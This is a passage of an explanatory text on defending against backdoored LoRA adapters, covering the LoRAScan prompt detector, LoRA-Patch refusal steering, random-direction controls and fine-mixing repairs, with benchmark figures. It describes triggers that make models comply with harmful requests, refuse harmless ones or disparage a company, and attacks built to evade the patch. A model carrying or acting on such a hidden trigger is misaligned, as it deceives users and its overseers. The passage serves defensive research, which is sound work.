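When an audit leaves it unclear whether an adapter has a backdoor, a company can reject the adapter anyway or run it with some protection. Some protections refuse prompts that seem to contain a trigger, while others change the model's activations as it runs or weaken the adapter's weights. None of these protections has a guarantee like the one Goldwasser and colleagues proved for adding noise to inputs.

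### Rejecting single prompts

LoRAScan, a detector, checks each prompt before the model answers it. Its developers expected a trigger to make the output of A, the matrix that compresses an adapter's input, unusually large at a few tokens.

They call each matrix that the adapter changes a site. At every site, the detector measures the size of A's output for each token of the prompt. If M is the largest of these sizes and ā is their average, the spike score is

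s = M × ln(1 + M / ā)

For four tokens with sizes 1, 1, 1 and 5, the score is 5 × ln 3.5 ≈ 6.3. If all four sizes were 5, the score would be 5 × ln 2 ≈ 3.5, because the activity would be spread evenly across the tokens.

To set up the detector, the company runs 40 ordinary prompts through the model with the adapter attached. This requires no triggers, labels or other adapters. At some sites the spike score varies a lot between ordinary prompts, which could hide the effect of a trigger, so the detector keeps only the 5% of sites where the score varies least. That would be about ten sites on a model with 196, like the one Lelle used.

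For a new prompt, the detector takes the spike score at each of these sites, subtracts the average for the 40 ordinary prompts and divides by their standard deviation. The average of the results is the prompt's overall score, S. The detector rejects the prompt if

S > median + 4.45 × MAD

where the median is that of the 40 ordinary prompts' overall scores, and MAD is the median distance of those scores from it. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one ordinary prompt in 1,000 would exceed this limit.

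LoRAScan's developers tested it on 75 backdoored adapters from a public benchmark, spanning five base models and five kinds of attack. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or make negative remarks. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of the 12,475 prompts with triggers. It also rejected 3.41% of the clean prompts, far more than one in 1,000, perhaps partly because 40 prompts are too few to estimate such an extreme limit. For one combination of model and behaviour, it rejected 7.3% of clean prompts.

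Monitoring every site caught 81% of the triggered prompts, monitoring a random 5% of sites caught 55%, and monitoring only the last layer caught 12%. Set-up took about 12 seconds per adapter, and each check took about 30 milliseconds. ONION, an older method that looks for out-of-place words in the prompt itself, took less than half as long per prompt but caught only 72%.

A company that handles 100,000 prompts a day would wrongly reject about 3,400 of them. It could answer the rejected prompts with the base model alone. A false alarm from a weight classifier like PEFTGuard is more serious, because the user loses the whole adapter.

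Rejected prompts may also help an auditor find the trigger. To clean a prompt before the model answers it, the developers suggest hiding one token at a time and watching for a fall in the score. An auditor could use the same procedure to pick out a suspicious phrase, then add that phrase to other prompts to confirm the backdoor.

The detector missed 1.5% of triggered prompts overall, but on the DeepSeek model it missed 48 of the 1,000 prompts (4.8%) meant to produce negative remarks. These 1,000 prompts came from five attacks, with 200 prompts each. If all 48 misses came from one attack, the detector missed 24% of that attack's prompts.

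The method assumes a clean base model and access to the model's internal activations. It also needs the adapter as a separate file, since a merged model no longer has a matrix A to monitor. All the triggers in the test were words or phrases, although some attacks required several in combination. The developers did not test an adaptive attacker, but they acknowledge that someone might design a backdoor to evade their detector.

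### Steering a model towards refusal

In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let the model answer every prompt but steer it by adding fixed vectors to its activations as it runs. They tested this on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

LoRA-Patch starts from the model's refusal direction, which at each layer is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Let b be this direction in the base model and c the direction with the adapter attached, both scaled to length 1. Then b·c is 1 if the adapter leaves the direction unchanged, and falls the further the adapter turns it. On Llama 3.1 8B, one clean adapter turned the direction moderately and five backdoored ones turned it much further. One clean adapter is too few to justify using b·c to detect backdoors, but LoRA-Patch can be used without deciding whether an adapter is backdoored.

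It next finds the part of c that is at right angles to b:

o = c − (b·c)b

and scales it to length 1, giving ô. In each of the last eight layers, it then changes the activation h to

h + 1.1b + 0.6ô

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with b = (1, 0) and c = (0.8, 0.6). Then b·c = 0.8, o = (0, 0.6) and ô = (0, 1), so the patch adds (1.1, 0.6) to every activation. The larger component, 1.1, pushes the model towards the base model's representation of refusal, and the smaller, 0.6, accounts for how the adapter has rotated that direction. Huo and colleagues describe this as realigning the adapter. But the patch adds the same vectors for every prompt, so it may be closer to making the model more inclined to refuse in general.

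The experiments covered five attacks on three base models. One attack used a single trigger word, two used phrases, one required several trigger parts to appear together, and one planted several independent triggers. The table gives averages over the five attacks, before and after the patch, for adapters trained on school mathematics and on common-sense questions.

| Base model | Attack success, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Attack success, common sense |
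|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.8% → 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% | 73.5% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% → 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 75.4% → 60.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% → 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% | 78.6% → 71.1% |

Making the patch took 14.8 seconds for Llama 3 8B and under 20 seconds for every model and adapter. This is quick, but the patch gives only partial protection, and it gave hardly any on Mistral's common-sense adapters. Better results may be possible, since average attack success on Llama 3 8B fell to 23%, with accuracy at 71%, when Huo and colleagues used general instructions instead of mathematics problems as the harmless prompts.

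They also tested adapters that an attacker had trained with the defence in mind. On Llama 3 8B, the patch reduced the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 79% to 35%, but it reduced the rate for these defence-aware attacks only from 79% to 62%. The defence does keep the "measurable effectiveness" they report, but an attack that works 62% of the time is still a serious threat.

### Comparing with random directions

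Strong enough steering can stop a backdoor simply by breaking the model. When Huo and colleagues steered the middle layers of Llama 3 8B instead of the last eight, attack success fell to zero, but so did accuracy in mathematics.

Pushes in random directions serve as a control. Suppose a push in a chosen direction lowers attack success from 100% to 60%. If pushes of the same size in random directions also lower it to about 60%, the choice of direction made no difference.

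In *Ghost Hunt*, posted in November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Steering along a direction built from the six questions behind Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes worked no better than steering along random directions. They found no single steering intervention that disabled every backdoor within a model family and left the models usable. A direction derived from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would have little need for the defence.

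This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that its probes can detect when a backdoor is active. A direction can indicate an active backdoor without controlling it, just as a speedometer needle shows a car's speed but turning the needle back doesn't slow the car.

LoRA-Patch has an easier task because it targets one known kind of harm, and a push towards refusal directly counters it. But its main experiments have no control with random directions, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on the refusal direction. The mathematics scores show that the patch didn't simply break the model.

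Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The common-sense test for LoRA-Patch was multiple-choice, so the model's almost unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence that the patch is harmless. A company whose adapter writes letters to customers would have to read some letters written with the patch in place.

### Diluting the adapter's weights

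Fine-mixing blends the weights of a suspect model with those of the clean base model and then fine-tunes the result on clean data. In the simplest kind of blend, with a share λ from the suspect model, each matrix becomes

(1 − λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + BA) = W₀ + λBA

For a LoRA adapter, this is the same as reducing its strength. If λ is 0.4, every change the adapter makes to the weights shrinks to 40% of its size, whether it serves the intended task or the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean examples can then restore performance on the intended task, and those examples don't contain the trigger that would restore the backdoor.

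Sun and colleagues compared three ways to repair a backdoored adapter that rates film reviews as positive or negative: fine-mixing, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer good answers to bad ones.

| Repair | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.88% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.80% | 93.92% |
| DPO | 0% | 64.56% |
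| Fine-mixing | 7.20% | 96.12% |

DPO removed the backdoor but left the adapter not much more accurate than guessing, which would be right half the time. Fine-mixing was the best compromise. With it, the attacker's answer appeared 7.2% of the time, not far above the 4.6% rate without an attack.

These figures come from a single adapter. Fine-mixing also requires clean examples of the adapter's task. Sun and colleagues tested their detector against adaptive attackers, but not this repair.

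Evidence about the fine-tuning step is mixed. In the LoRAScan experiments, fine-tuning on clean data cut average attack success from 97% to 9%. In Huo and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 8B, it didn't help; average attack success was 77% before and 78% after. This is probably because they used a small set of clean mathematics examples, which teach a model nothing about when to refuse, whereas clean film reviews train the model on the same decision that the backdoor corrupts.

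Fine-tuning can also lower attack success without repairing the model. One group of backdoors in the LoRAScan experiments made Llama 3 comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning reduced their success rate from 86% to 52%, but compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger rose from 3% to 52%. The trigger no longer made a difference because fine-tuning had damaged the model's safety training. Evaluating a repair therefore requires measuring the bad behaviour without the trigger as well.

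### What the remaining attack success means for a user

How much the remaining risk matters depends on who supplies the trigger. An attacker who sends injections to a filter like Lelle's can reword a failed message and try again. If a defence lowers the chance of success from 77% to 39% per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.61³, or about 77%, so the attacker needs two extra messages to regain the original chance of success.

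At LoRAScan's average miss rate of 1.5%, an attacker would need about 46 independent attempts for an even chance of success. The company would also see dozens of rejected prompts, perhaps from the same account. Steering and fine-mixing give no such warning, because they don't flag suspicious prompts.

Sometimes honest users trigger a backdoor by accident. An adapter might disparage a certain company whenever someone mentions it. Those users aren't trying to set it off, so a defence that halves the backdoor's success rate roughly halves the harm.

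Measuring a backdoor's remaining success rate requires the trigger, which the researchers knew but the user of a stranger's adapter doesn't. A company could train a few backdoored adapters for its own task and base model and test the defence on those, although the stranger's backdoor may be of a different kind. Even a measured rate close to zero doesn't prove that a repair has removed the backdoor. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) found this for several methods, including LoRA-Patch.
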